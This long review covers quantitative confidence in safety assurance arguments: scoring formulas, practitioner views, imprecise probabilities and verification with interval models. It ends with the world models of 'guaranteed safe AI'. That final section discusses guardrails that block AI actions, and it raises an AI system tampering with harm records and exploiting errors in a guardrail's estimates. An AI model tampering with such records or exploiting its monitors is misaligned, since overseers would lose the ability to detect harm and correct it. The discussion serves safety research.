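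Another counterexample uses a method that scores claims from −2, for "strongly unsatisfied", to 2, for "strongly satisfied". A system has ten hazards. There is excellent evidence that nine of them are under control, but the responsible engineer thinks the tenth probably isn't. The system still scores 1.85 for safety, because the nine good scores outweigh the bad one. If the analysts list the first nine hazards as a single hazard, the score falls to 1.25, although neither the system nor the evidence has changed.

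Bloomfield and Rushby restate this problem with percentages. If an assessor is 95% confident in one subclaim and 50% confident in another, the average is 72.5%. Replacing the first with ten smaller subclaims, each at 95%, raises the average to 90.9%. Counting removed defeaters has the same weakness.

A method can fail in extreme cases and still be better than unaided judgement in ordinary ones. Graydon and Holloway accept this but say that the method's supporters would have to demonstrate it. They suggest checking whether different analysts get similar results from the same argument, whether different acceptable arguments for the same system give similar results, and whether systems with higher scores have fewer accidents. Agreement alone would not be enough, because a method that always reported "medium confidence" would be perfectly repeatable. This limitation is relevant to Barrett and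 colleagues, who used language models instead of human experts to estimate probabilities, partly because the results would be reproducible.

New proposals still rely on illustrative examples. In *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026) use subjective logic, a relative of Dempster–Shafer theory that divides each opinion into belief, disbelief and uncertainty. With their usual settings, eight favourable observations and no unfavourable ones give a belief of 0.8 and an uncertainty of 0.2. They extend this kind of calculation to a whole argument and demonstrate it on one simple example.

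### Choosing the formula by how the subclaims relate

Bloomfield and Rushby replied to Graydon and Holloway in a report dated December 2025 and posted online in March 2026. They say that most of the implausible results arise because the methods use one calculation both to decide whether an argument is sound and to measure its strength. In their approach, assessors first check the logic and resolve the defeaters. They calculate confidence only if the argument passes, and they choose the formula for each step based on how its subclaims support the claim above.

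The choice makes a large difference. The table applies five of their formulas to three subclaims with confidence values of 90%, 85% and 80%.

| How the subclaims relate | Formula | Confidence in the claim above |
|---|---|---|
| All are needed, and they may be connected in any way | Sum of doubts | 55% |
| All are needed, and they are independent | Product | 61% |
| Each covers a separate, equally important part of the risk | Average | 85% |
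| All address the same doubts, and the strongest covers everything the others do | Highest value | 90% |
| Each addresses the same doubts independently | Product of doubts | 99.7% |

The remaining doubt ranges from 45% to 0.3%, a factor of 150, although the assessor's confidence in the subclaims is the same in every row. Wrongly treating two tests as independent can therefore cause a much larger error than misjudging a subclaim by a few percentage points. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend trying several formulas when the relationship is unclear and investigating further if the answers differ significantly.

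Bloomfield and Rushby also multiply each result by confidence in a side-claim, a condition that the step needs to be valid. For example, suppose testing gives 95% confidence that a program has no unreachable code, and static analysis (examining the code without running it) gives 90%. If the two are independent, the doubts of 5% and 10% multiply to 0.5%, and confidence rises to 99.5%. But if the assessor is only 90% confident that the two methods are different enough, the final figure is about 89.5%. Bloomfield and Rushby take this to mean that the second method adds little, but the figure is lower than the 95% from testing alone, even though the static analysis was favourable. This happens because the testing adds nothing to the calculated confidence if the side-claim is false.

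### Whether the new numbers are right

The logic check is a good safeguard against an average hiding a bad score. An assessor who believes that one hazard is probably not under control can't accept the subclaim that it is, so the assessment stops before anyone calculates an average.

Bloomfield and Rushby's answer to the split subclaim is weaker. They call the example contrived, because hazards usually divide naturally, and add that a tenth of a test campaign would give less confidence than the whole. Dividing evidence does reduce confidence, but Graydon and Holloway divided only the hazard. Someone who is 95% confident that a proof rules out a hazard should be at least 95% confident that it rules out any part of that hazard. The weights in Bloomfield and Rushby's averaging formula provide a better answer. If the original subclaim carries half the weight, its ten parts should share that half,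 and the result stays at 72.5%.

The averaging formula can also overstate confidence that the program is safe. If each of the 20 subclaims at 99% deals with a separate hazard, the formula gives 99%, compared with about 80% from the older rules. The 99% figure is reasonable as the chance that the team has dealt with whichever hazard arises next, but the claim that the program is safe normally means that the team has dealt with all 20. The probability of that could be anywhere from 80% to 99%, and it reaches 99% only if the subclaims are all true together or all false together.

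For the hazard list, Bloomfield and Rushby multiply the 90% by confidence that the list is complete. The result is 89.9% when that confidence is 99.9%, 76.5% when it is 85%, and 0.009% when it is 0.01%. Graydon and Holloway actually used 0.1%, which gives 0.09%. Bloomfield and Rushby call their values "appropriate", though they say the logic check would reject an argument with a list that doubtful before the calculation.

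Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues (2025), in *Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic*, mention another possible formula, which treats a claim as 50% likely when its justification fails. All three approaches can be written as

confidence in safety = 0.9 × c + r × (1 − c),

where c is confidence that the hazard list is complete and r is the chance that the system is safe if the list is incomplete.

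| Confidence that the list is complete | 2012 network (r = 0.864) | Hafver and colleagues' formula (r = 0.5) | Bloomfield and Rushby's method (r = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 90.0% | 90.0% | 89.9% |
| 85% | 89.5% | 84.0% | 76.5% |
| 0.1% | 86.4% | 50.0% | 0.09% |

The disagreement is entirely about r, which corresponds to the hardest term to estimate in Ord and colleagues' formula for a flawed argument. None of the three values comes from data. A system with an overlooked hazard may still be safe, so setting r to zero is a cautious assumption rather than an estimate. Bloomfield and Rushby's result is therefore better read as confidence that the argument succeeds, a lower limit on confidence that the system is safe.

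Their reply shows that the numbers in this example fall, as they should, when a crucial assumption becomes doubtful, but it doesn't show that the numbers are right. Bloomfield and Rushby do not compare their results with the records of real systems or test whether different assessors would choose the same formulas. They recommend the method for more modest purposes, such as finding weak parts of an argument or deciding where less evidence would be acceptable. Errors that affect every option equally matter less for these purposes, but choosing the wrong formula for one part of an argument could still lead assessors to put their effort in the wrong place.

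Hafver and colleagues warn against using the formula they mention, because its results would look more precise than the underlying knowledge justifies. A calculated number also doesn't show how much people knew when they chose its inputs. They prefer to label each claim true, false or uncertain, and to reject any argument that still contains an uncertain claim. They have not yet tested this approach on real cases.

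### What practitioners think

*How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (Diemert, Shortt and Weber, 2024) reports interviews with 19 people who had worked on real assurance cases in industries including cars, aviation, defence and nuclear power, and who had an average of 16 years' experience in assurance. The researchers recruited them through their own professional networks, so the proportions may not hold for the whole profession.

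Thirteen of the 19 participants had a negative opinion of quantitative methods, one had a positive opinion, and the rest had no opinion or gave unclear answers. Only two participants had used such a method on a real system. Some critics argued that "a number with no basis in reality is worse than no number", because people who trust numbers elsewhere in engineering may trust this one too. Others doubted that experts could turn their knowledge into reliable inputs, or that they could defend a figure such as 86% to a regulator. Participants also found the results hard to interpret, since nobody had established whether 0.82 was enough to put a system into service.

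The amount of work was another obstacle. Diemert and colleagues describe a Dempster–Shafer method that needs four numbers for each item at the bottom of the argument and three for each claim above. They cite an industrial argument with about 500 elements, which would require 1,500 to 2,000 numbers.

These opinions are weak evidence about accuracy, because at least 12 of the 13 critics had never used such a method on a real system. Of the two participants who had, one was positive and found that experts gave more useful assessments when they started from an arbitrary figure and revised it. The other's opinion was unclear. Barrett and colleagues found it hard to produce credible numbers but thought that trying to do so could improve a safety case.

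All 19 participants relied on reviews by colleagues or independent experts, 12 used defeaters and nine used checklists. Some had doubts about these methods too. One thought people put too much trust in peer review, and others said it was hard to know when to stop looking for defeaters. Nearly half mentioned that different people can reach different results, with or without numbers. The study did not test whether the participants' reviews led to more accurate verdicts than a calculation.

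## Using ranges and sets of probabilities instead of one number

An assessor who can't defend 1 in 10,000 as the chance that a specification is wrong might still be able to defend "between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 100". Critics who think a precise figure is invented might accept a range if it is as wide as the evidence requires. Statisticians and philosophers have worked out how to reason with such ranges, and verification tools now use them.

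### Lower and upper probabilities

Daniel Ellsberg described the standard example in 1961. An urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. The probability of drawing red is 1/3, while the probability of blue could be anything from 0 to 2/3. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, but would also rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single probability for blue fits both choices, because the first implies that blue is less likely than red and the second implies that it is more likely.

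A credal set is a set of probability distributions that people use when the evidence does not single out one. For the urn, it contains every distribution that gives red 1/3 and divides the remaining 2/3 between blue and yellow. The lower probability of a claim is the smallest value that any distribution in the set gives it, and the upper probability is the largest. They are linked by the rule

lower probability of X = 1 − upper probability of not-X.

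If the upper probability that a specification is wrong is 1%, the lower probability that it is right is 99%.

Peter Walley's 1991 book *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* gave the theory of imprecise probabilities one of its standard foundations. In betting terms, the lower probability is the most you would pay for a bet that returns $1 if the claim is true, and the upper probability is the least you would accept to sell that bet. You can decline to trade at prices between the two. The theory therefore rejects the first premise of the Dutch book argument, which requires one fair price for both buying and selling.

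When new evidence arrives, the usual method applies Bayes' theorem to every distribution in the set and takes the smallest and largest results. Conservative Bayesian inference does the same but keeps only the most pessimistic result. Its figure of 3.9 × 10⁻⁶, for an assessor who was 90% confident of perfection and then saw 10,000 successes, is therefore an upper probability.

### What a range can mean

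Suppose nine experts put a failure probability at 0.001 and three put it at 0.1. The range from 0.001 to 0.1 shows their disagreement, which an average would hide. Averaging can also create beliefs that nobody holds, as an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) shows. One assessor gives each of two channels a 1/3 chance of being faulty, another gives each a 2/3 chance, and both consider the faults independent. The average of their opinions gives each channel a 1/2 chance of being faulty, but gives a 5/18 chance that both are, rather than the 1/4 that independence requires. It therefore makes the faults dependent, which both assessors deny. A set containing only their two opinions avoids this, but credal sets usually also include every mixture of their members, which brings the dependence back. The truth may still lie outside the range of opinions.

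Other ranges follow from a theorem. If an assessor is 95% confident that the specification is right and 99% confident that the proof is valid, the probability that both are true is between 94% and 95%, however the two are connected. In general,

max(0, P(X) + P(Y) − 1) ≤ P(X and Y) ≤ min(P(X), P(Y)).

This range needs no judgement beyond the two starting figures, and it is correct if they are.

A range can also express a refusal to judge beyond the evidence. The philosopher Adam Elga imagines a stranger who pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste out of a bag. Elga asks how likely the next object is to be toothpaste. Walley thought that with so little information "there are limits to the power of reason". Someone who has to give a single number might choose 0.5, the same number they would give for heads on a coin they had tossed hundreds of times. Defenders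 of single numbers reply that new evidence would change the toothpaste estimate much more than the coin estimate. But that doesn't explain why someone might reasonably prefer to bet on the coin before any new evidence arrives.

A range can be wide because the evidence is scarce or because it conflicts. For example, two reliable witnesses who contradict each other can produce a wide range even when there is plenty of evidence. An assessor who reports a range therefore needs to explain where it came from.

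### A range for the two-channel system

Littlewood and Rushby simplify their bound on the failure probability of a two-channel system to C + PA × PB, where C covers faults common to both channels, PA is the probability that the complex channel fails on a demand, and PB is the probability that the simple channel is imperfect. Suppose the assessor will say only that C lies between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁴, PA between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³, and PB between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻². Increasing any of the three increases the result, so its limits are

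lowest: 10⁻⁷ + 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁷
highest: 10⁻⁴ + 10⁻³ × 10⁻² = 1.1 × 10⁻⁴.

The upper limit is a thousand times the lower one, and C accounts for 91% of the upper limit. The table shows what the assessor would gain by settling some of the figures.

| What the assessor settles | Range for the bound | Highest ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ to 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 1,000 |
| PA and PB, both at 10⁻⁴ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ to 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 909 |
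| C, at 10⁻⁵ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ to 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 2 |

As with single figures, better channels hardly lower the upper limit, while work on the requirements they share could lower it a great deal.

The range is enough for some decisions. Every value in it meets a target of 10⁻³, and none is low enough to demonstrate the 10⁻⁷ required at Sizewell B. For a target of 10⁻⁵, the answer depends on where in the range the right figure lies. Taking the midpoint doesn't settle this, because the ordinary midpoint (5.5 × 10⁻⁵) misses the target, the midpoint on a logarithmic scale (3.5 × 10⁻⁶) meets it, and the range gives no reason to prefer either.

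### Proofs that cover a whole set of models

Many verification tools describe a system and its surroundings as a Markov model, a list of states with the probability of moving from each state to the next. If engineers don't know those probabilities exactly, they can replace each one with an interval. A proof about the resulting interval Markov model covers every model whose probabilities lie within the intervals.

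Liell-Cock and Staton (2026), in *Imprecise Probabilistic Programming, Precisely*, give the example of a robot that needs two successful moves to reach its goal. Each move succeeds with a probability between 0.6 and 0.9, so the chance of reaching the goal in two moves is between 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 and 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. A tool can prove that the chance is at least 0.35, but not that it is at least 0.5. According to *Temporal Logic Control of Nonlinear Stochastic Systems with Online Performance Optimization* (2026), tools such as PRISM and Storm can do this for models that also include choices of action. They find the choices that give the best result when the probabilities are as unfavourable as the intervals allow.

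Fast methods can make the final range wider than it needs to be. Liell-Cock and Staton describe a program whose expected score is exactly zero whatever the value of an unknown probability. Their fastest method gives a range from −5 to 5 because it lets two appearances of that probability take different values. The wider range is still safe to rely on, since it contains the right answer. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) notes that finding the exact worst case is NP-hard for general sets, so no efficient method is known. Researchers therefore usually assume that the probabilities in one state can vary independently of those in another. If a slippery floor affects every move the robot makes, this assumption allows combinations of probabilities that could never occur.

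Engineers can calculate the intervals from data. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) use them to build shields, programs that stop an AI agent from taking actions that make it too likely to break a safety rule. They sampled each action up to 20,000 times in a simulator and calculated intervals that should, with 95% confidence, all contain the true probabilities. They compared these shields with ones built from single best estimates in three simulated environments, including a version of Pac-Man. With small and moderate samples, the shields based on single estimates frequently missed the required level of safety. The shields based on intervals met it, though they made the agent very cautious at first, and with the smallest samples the intervals were sometimes too wide to build a shield. Each measurement of safety used only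 15 episodes, repeated with three random seeds, so the experiment provides only weak evidence about how often rare violations occur.

If the true model lies outside the set, the theorem is still valid but gives no limit on the danger. With this method, unlucky samples have up to a 5% chance of producing such a set. The model may also lack a transition that nobody has observed. After 20,000 samples without it, its probability could still be as high as about 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ at 95% confidence. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues point out that samples can never prove a transition impossible, so to rule one out they have to assume that every real transition has at least some minimum probability.

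Wider intervals help only with errors that the model can represent. *Scalable Robust MCTS with Anytime Deterministic Optimality Guarantees* (2026) describes a planner that uses a set of probabilities in which every transition probability can vary, except those that are zero in the original model. In its experiments, the researchers knew the true model and chose a set big enough to contain it. The builders of a reactor model can't do that. If their model has no state in which all four sensors freeze, the set won't include that hazard, however much they widen the intervals.

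One safeguard is to watch for signs that the set no longer covers how the system actually behaves. In *Safeguarded AI*, the plan of a British government research programme, Ammann proposes checking during operation whether new observations fit the mathematical model. Such a check might detect four sensor readings that never fluctuate. It would be less likely to detect a slow drift that looks like normal operation, or an accident that gives no warning.

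### Whether a range can be wrong

A range from 0 to 1 is useless even though it always contains the true probability. *probly* (2026), a software library for machine learning, therefore measures both how often credal sets contain the true probabilities and how narrow the sets are. This requires test cases with known true probabilities.

Checking whether a set of probabilities contains the true ones is difficult because the true ones are usually unknown. An image classifier may give a set of probabilities for "cat" and "dog", but the data contain just one label for each image. *A calibration test for evaluating set-based epistemic uncertainty representations* (Jürgens, Mortier and colleagues, 2025) describes an indirect test. It combines the predictions of several models and looks for a well-calibrated mixture, one for which things predicted with 70% probability happen about 70% of the time.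 If no mixture passes, the set does not contain the true probabilities. A set that passes may still be wrong, because predictions can be well calibrated without matching the true probabilities. On two standard image collections, the test rejected sets more often for the collection with more categories, and the results differed considerably between measures of calibration.

Other methods adjust the sets in advance. *Optimal Conformal Prediction under Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) uses sets that are guaranteed to contain the true probabilities for a chosen proportion of cases, as long as new cases resemble those used for the adjustment. An assessor with thousands of similar cases can therefore show that a range is too narrow. A single reactor specification has no such record, so a range is as hard to refute as a single number.

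Honest ranges are also harder to reward than honest single probabilities. Some scoring rules give experts their best expected score when they report their actual probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a proof that no rule giving a single numerical score has this property for ranges. An expert can widen a range to avoid blame or narrow it to gain approval.

### When evidence widens the range

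Suppose an assessor is sure there is exactly a 1% chance that the specification is wrong, and asks a new AI tool to review it. The assessor knows little about the tool, which might catch from 10% to 90% of wrong specifications and might raise a false alarm about from 10% to 90% of right ones.

If the tool reports no error, Bayes' theorem gives a range from 0.11% (if the tool is good) to 8.3% (if its reports are misleading). If the tool reports an error, the range is the same. Whatever the tool reports, the assessor's probability widens from exactly 1% to this range, an effect called dilation.

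The philosopher Roger White gave an example that makes the effect look even stranger. Someone paints over the heads and tails markings on a fair coin, writes the true one of two opposite statements on the heads side and the false one on the tails side, and tosses it. If you have no idea which statement is true, seeing either one land face up changes your probability of heads from exactly 1/2 to the whole range from 0 to 1.

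Dilation matters in practice because it can give an operator a reason not to ask for a review. If a regulator accepts a specification only when the upper probability of error is below 3%, this one passes before the review and fails after it, even if the tool finds nothing. I. J. Good proved in 1967 that for someone who uses single probabilities, free information never makes the expected result of a decision worse. That guarantee does not hold for ranges, at least in its original form.

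A common reply treats the set as a committee whose members each hold one precise opinion. Every member responds sensibly to the review, but those who trust the tool and those who distrust it move in opposite directions. Members who distrust the tool assign the 8.3% after a report of no error, while those who trust it assign the 8.3% after a report of an error. The two ranges therefore look the same although the opinions behind them differ. The assessor can find out which members are right by testing the tool on specifications with known errors.

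Bradley and Steele, in *Uncertainty, learning, and the “Problem” of dilation*, consider two ways of avoiding dilation: changing the rule for learning, or excluding the sets of probabilities that cause it. In this example, the assessor could exclude the possibility that the tool is worse than chance. If the tool catches between 50% and 90% of errors and raises false alarms on 10% to 50% of correct specifications, the probability of an error after it reports none ranges from 0.11% to 1%. This is an improvement, but the assessor needs evidence for the new limits.

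### Starting from ignorance

An assessor who knows nothing about the specification might start with a range from 0 to 1 for the probability that it is wrong. If a reviewer who catches 90% of errors and never raises a false alarm then finds nothing, the upper limit stays at 1, because someone who was already certain of an error would conclude that the reviewer missed it. Further reviews that find nothing don't lower the limit either, a problem philosophers call belief inertia.

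Excluding only certainty is not enough, because an upper limit that starts at 99% falls only to 91% after one clean review. Walley accepted that starting from total ignorance yields no useful conclusions, but replied that a set of probabilities based on very weak assumptions can still yield reasonable ones. Suppose each prior distribution in the set has the same weight as two observed demands on a program, and the priors differ in how many of those two count as failures. Before any testing, the probability of failure on the next demand ranges from 0 to 1. After 10,000 successes, it ranges from 0 to 2/10,002, or about 2 × 10⁻⁴. The assessor can learn from the tests because the weight of each prior is limited. Someone has to justify choosing two demands rather than 2,000, though the choice matters less as testing continues.

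Verification tools avoid the problem differently. In *Efficient Solution and Learning of Robust Factored MDPs* (2025), the set contains every possible distribution when there are no data. When data arrive, the method calculates a new set from them instead of updating the old one, so it has no prior beliefs that the data might fail to change. The guarantee is about how often the method produces a set that contains the truth, not about what anyone should believe.

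### Choosing with a range

Suppose the two-channel system will face 100 demands in its lifetime, and a failure would cost $100 billion. An extra safeguard that removes the risk costs $50 million. Without the safeguard, the range calculated earlier gives an expected loss between $1.1 million and $1.1 billion.

Under a worst-case rule, the plant judges each option by its least favourable probability, so it buys the $50 million safeguard. It would also buy a $1 billion safeguard, even if the lower end of the range were right and the expected saving were only $1.1 million. A more permissive rule, proposed by Isaac Levi, allows any option that is best according to at least one probability in the set. This rule allows the plant either to buy the $50 million safeguard or to do without it, so the manager still has to choose between them.

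Elga used a pair of bets on a coin of unknown bias to argue that ranges lead to bad decisions. One bet loses $10 on heads and wins $15 on tails, and the other does the reverse. Each has an expected value somewhere between −$10 and $15, so someone who applies the worst-case rule to each bet separately refuses both, even though taking both guarantees a $5 gain. Elga argued that no decision rule for ranges could require accepting at least one of the bets, but later acknowledged that some can. The simplest remedy is to consider the bets together, and a plant can likewise plan its safeguards together.

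Defenders of ranges also think it is acceptable for a method to leave a choice open. If the evidence supports both buying the safeguard and doing without it, they argue, a method that always picks one relies on a hidden assumption. Someone still has to choose, but they can then give their actual reason, such as that a disaster would be much worse than wasting $50 million.

### The limits need reasons too

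If a single probability is too precise, a range with two precise limits may seem no better. The philosopher Jon Williamson asks why anyone who replaces a number with a set should stop there instead of going on to sets of sets. The usual answer is that, in practice, people need only as much detail as their problem requires. For example, an artillery officer ignores the Moon's gravity, while someone predicting tides includes it.

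A range works well when a decision depends on one limit. To show that the two-channel system meets a target of 10⁻³, the assessor only has to claim that C is below about 9.9 × 10⁻⁴, which is much easier to defend than a C of 10⁻⁵. A range can also replace an invented figure within a calculation. In the one with a catch-all hypothesis, for instance, the assessor could let the chance that a review misses an unlisted error vary from 0 to 1. But the probability reserved for unlisted errors would still be a guess, and it would largely determine the upper limit.

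How good the limits are depends on the evidence for them. Tests can support an upper limit for PA, and samples can support limits for a transition probability, but there is no similar evidence for C, which matters most here. An upper limit of 10⁻⁴ for C means at least 99.99% confidence that the channels share no dangerous mistake. A range avoids the false precision of a single number, but critics who reject a precise C for lack of evidence can reject this upper limit for the same reason. An assessor who thinks there is a 1% chance of a shared misunderstanding has to raise the limit to 0.01, and the system then no longer meets even the target of 10⁻³.

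## Errors in the world models of guaranteed safe AI

Engineers have to model only one reactor to prove its shutdown program safe. A general-purpose AI system may deal with people, markets and other software, so a safety proof for it depends on a much larger description of the world, which leaves more room for mistakes. Some AI researchers still want developers to supply such proofs, and have proposed ways to calculate how much errors in the description weaken them.

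### The 2024 proposal

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, argued that testing cannot show that a powerful AI system is safe, because testers may miss the inputs that make it do harm. They want developers to provide a quantitative safety guarantee, a proof or bound on how likely the system is to cause harm. It has three components:

- The world model describes mathematically what would happen after anything the AI system might do.
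- The safety specification defines which outcomes are acceptable.
- The verifier proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or calculates an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

In the formal definition, π is the rule by which the system chooses its actions, m is the world model, and ψ(π, m) is a number from 0 to 1 that grades the system's behaviour in that model. The verifier calculates or estimates ψ(π, m), and the system qualifies if the result is acceptable. This calculation does not involve the real world, so the definition also requires the model to include every future effect of the system that matters to the specification. No verifier can check this, because it never compares the model with the world. Engineers make the same kind of claim when they say that a hazard list is complete.

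One of the paper's examples is an AI system that decides which DNA sequences a laboratory may make. The specification forbids sequences that could help someone produce a pathogen, and the world model describes how molecular structure relates to disease. If the model represents a dangerous sequence as harmless, the system can approve it even if the proof is correct.

Dalrymple and colleagues grade world models from level 0 (no explicit model) to level 5, according to how much safety they would provide. At level 1, the model is a neural network that nobody can inspect, so an error could be anywhere. At level 3, human experts have audited the whole model. At level 4, a proof connects the model to the laws of physics, but the starting conditions can still be wrong. For example, physics can't settle whether a molecule is poisonous without facts about human cells. Level 5 avoids model error by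 requiring the specification to hold in every possible world, which suits some properties of software but not a rule against harming people. Developers can mix levels. For human behaviour, they suggest a set of possible behaviours, much like a credal set, with a proof that covers all of them.

Two of the paper's authors, David Dalrymple and then Nora Ammann, have directed Safeguarded AI, a programme run by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) to develop these ideas.

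### A chance of error at every step

In a footnote, Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple example of how to allow for model error. Suppose the world model is wrong with probability at most ε per step, and a proof shows that the system is safe in the model for n steps. They conclude that the system will be safe in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ.

If ε is 10⁻⁴ and n is 10,000, the guaranteed probability is about 37%. A system that makes ten decisions a second takes 10,000 steps in about 17 minutes. To guarantee 99% over the same run, ε would have to be about 10⁻⁶.

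Even the 37% depends on a condition that the footnote doesn't mention. The probability of a run without errors is

P(no error at step 1) × P(no error at step 2, given none at step 1) × …

and so on up to step n. Every factor is at least 1 − ε only if ε limits the chance of an error at each step *given that there has been no error so far*. If ε only limits the chance of an error at each step considered by itself, the assessor has to add the chances, and the guarantee is 1 − nε.

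| Steps | (1 − ε)ⁿ, with ε = 10⁻⁴ | 1 − nε, with ε = 10⁻⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.0% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 90.5% | 90% |
| 5,000 | 60.7% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 36.8% | 0 |

The chance of completing a run without an error can be zero even when an error is unlikely at each step. Suppose a hospital's computers install one update during every run of 10,000 steps, the update is equally likely to come at any step, and the AI system's world model is wrong only at the step when the update is installed. The chance of an error at any given step is 1 in 10,000, but every run contains an error.

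Dependence between errors can also raise the chance of a run without errors. If the model is either wrong at every step, with a probability of 1 in 10,000, or right at every step, a run of any length has a 99.99% chance of containing no errors. An error rate of 10⁻⁴ per step is therefore compatible with any chance of an error-free run from 0 to 99.99%. As with the two protection systems at Sizewell B, the assessor has to know how the errors depend on each other.

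The formula is conservative in one respect, because a system may stay safe even when its model is wrong. But it is unclear what "wrong" means for a model that predicts probabilities. A model that rules out temperatures above 50 degrees is wrong if the temperature reaches 60, but one day's weather cannot show that a forecast of a 70% chance of rain was wrong.

### Where the error rate could come from

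Developers could run the system and count how often observations contradict the model. To show with 95% confidence that ε is below one in a million, they would need about three million independent steps without an error, which is feasible for many software systems. But the count is evidence about later steps only if those steps resemble the earlier ones.

Dalrymple and colleagues say that powerful AI is likely to create unprecedented situations, and that developers should assume it will. Their example is that human drivers might drive more aggressively around self-driving cars once they get used to them. They use this to argue against relying on tests, but it counts just as much against relying on an ε estimated from tests.

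An AI system may also favour plans that its model is wrong about. Suppose it compares 10,000 plans, and each has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of being a dangerous plan that the model rates as excellent. A plan chosen at random would be dangerous one time in 10,000. But there is a 63% chance that at least one of the plans is dangerous, and if one is, a system that picks whichever looks best will probably choose it. The paper warns of a similar effect in specifications, where a measure that normally tracks harm can stop doing so once a system optimises for it.

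One remedy in the paper is to approve a system for a short period, watch for signs that the model is inaccurate, and switch to a trusted backup if they appear. For 100 steps, both formulas give a guarantee of at least 99%. But 100 such periods add up to 10,000 steps, so the overall guarantee is no better than for a single 10,000-step approval unless each review provides new evidence that the model still fits.

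### Bounding harm across plausible theories

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, avoid the need for ε by considering many possible world models, which they call theories. A guardrail, a program that can block an AI system's actions, gives each theory a probability and updates it by Bayes' theorem as data arrive. Each theory predicts how likely a proposed action is to cause harm. The guardrail must find an upper limit on the probability of harm under the true theory without knowing which theory is true.

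Here is an invented example with four theories.

| Theory | Probability, given the data | Chance that the action causes harm |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0.1% |
| B | 30% | 0.2% |
| C | 9% | 5% |
| D | 1% | 90% |

The average chance of harm, weighted by the theories' probabilities, is about 1.5%, which would be dangerously low if D were true. Using the highest chance of harm from any theory would be safe, but then any far-fetched theory could block an action. Bengio and colleagues therefore discard theories that the data have made too improbable. They rank the theories by probability and keep each one whose probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. The limit is the highest chance of harm among the theories they keep.

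Let p be the true theory's probability before any data arrived, and let δ be an acceptable chance that the method fails. Bengio and colleagues prove that if α is less than δ × p, then with probability at least 1 − δ the limit is valid at every step. Because the data come from the true theory, they rarely lower its probability much, and the chance that this probability ever falls below δ × p is at most δ. While it stays above that level, the guardrail keeps the true theory, so the highest figure among the theories it keeps can't be lower than the true one.

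If the four theories started out equally probable, p is 0.25. 90% confidence then requires α below 0.025. With α at 0.024, the guardrail drops D and the limit is 5%. With the same evidence, 99% confidence requires α below 0.0025, so the guardrail keeps D and the limit is 90%.

This method allows the data to be dependent and the world to change, but the true theory must be on the list from the start, with a known minimum for p. If p is one in a million and δ is 1%, α must be below 10⁻⁸, so any theory with a probability above 10⁻⁸ can block an action. If nobody has included the true theory, p is zero and no α works. Adding "something else" to the list doesn't solve this, because that entry makes no predictions about the data or harm.

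Bengio and colleagues also prove a simpler result for independent data from an unchanging source. After enough data, the guardrail can use whichever theory has the highest product of probability and predicted harm. The theorem doesn't specify how much data is needed, and the researchers consider its assumptions unrealistic.

They tested the guardrails on a simulated slot machine with ten arms, which explodes if a payout is too high. The true theory was always one of 1,024 candidates that started out equally probable, so the experiment didn't test what happens when the true theory isn't among the candidates. With a low α, the guardrail rejected almost every action, which prevented explosions but earned little reward. With a high α, explosions were frequent. With an α in between, the guardrail did about as well as one that used the average chance of harm. Even a guardrail that knew the true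 theory allowed many explosions when it accepted actions with up to a 10% chance of one, because 25 actions that each have a 10% chance of an explosion have a 93% chance of causing at least one.

The paper also considers an AI system that tampers with the records of harm. The theories "harm has occurred" and "harm is on record" fit the data equally well until the records first fail, so earlier data cannot distinguish them. With a small enough α, the guardrail very probably keeps both theories, and it can block the first attempt at tampering if tampering is harm under one of them. But a real guardrail would have to estimate these probabilities with a neural network, and Bengio and colleagues leave open how to stop an AI agent from exploiting errors in those estimates.

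### Adding up separate errors

He, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems*, think that nobody can yet prove a self-driving car or household robot safe in every situation. They propose proving instead that its failure rate is below a threshold θ. Engineers would verify the system formally in as many situations as they can and test it in a simulator in the rest. Their theorem states that the failure rate in those remaining situations is below θ if

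failure rate in the simulator + sampling error + system error + environment error < θ.

Sampling error arises because testers can run only a limited number of simulations. System error comes from differences between the simulated car and the real one, and environment error comes from differences between the simulated and real surroundings. Since the formula adds the errors, it doesn't require them to be independent.

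Suppose the target is fewer than one failure in 100,000 journeys, and a simulated car completes a million journeys without failing. With 95% confidence, the sampling error is at most about three in a million. But if one real journey in 10,000 meets a flooded road, the car always fails there, and the simulator never includes floods, the environment error is one in 10,000. This is ten times the target, and running more simulations won't reduce it.

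He and colleagues acknowledge that environment error is hard to calculate, because real situations vary in many ways. They suggest estimating it by comparing simulated data with real data, but real data contain few examples of the rare situations that matter most. Their claim that this approach is as reliable as a proof covering every situation holds only if engineers can find limits on all three errors. Standard statistics can provide a limit on the sampling error, but the other two need new methods.

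### Whether a good enough model is possible

*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like complete sets of symbolic rules, and that even with such rules, it would be very hard to get accurate enough data about starting conditions to prove strong guarantees. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds said that one proposal would require "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

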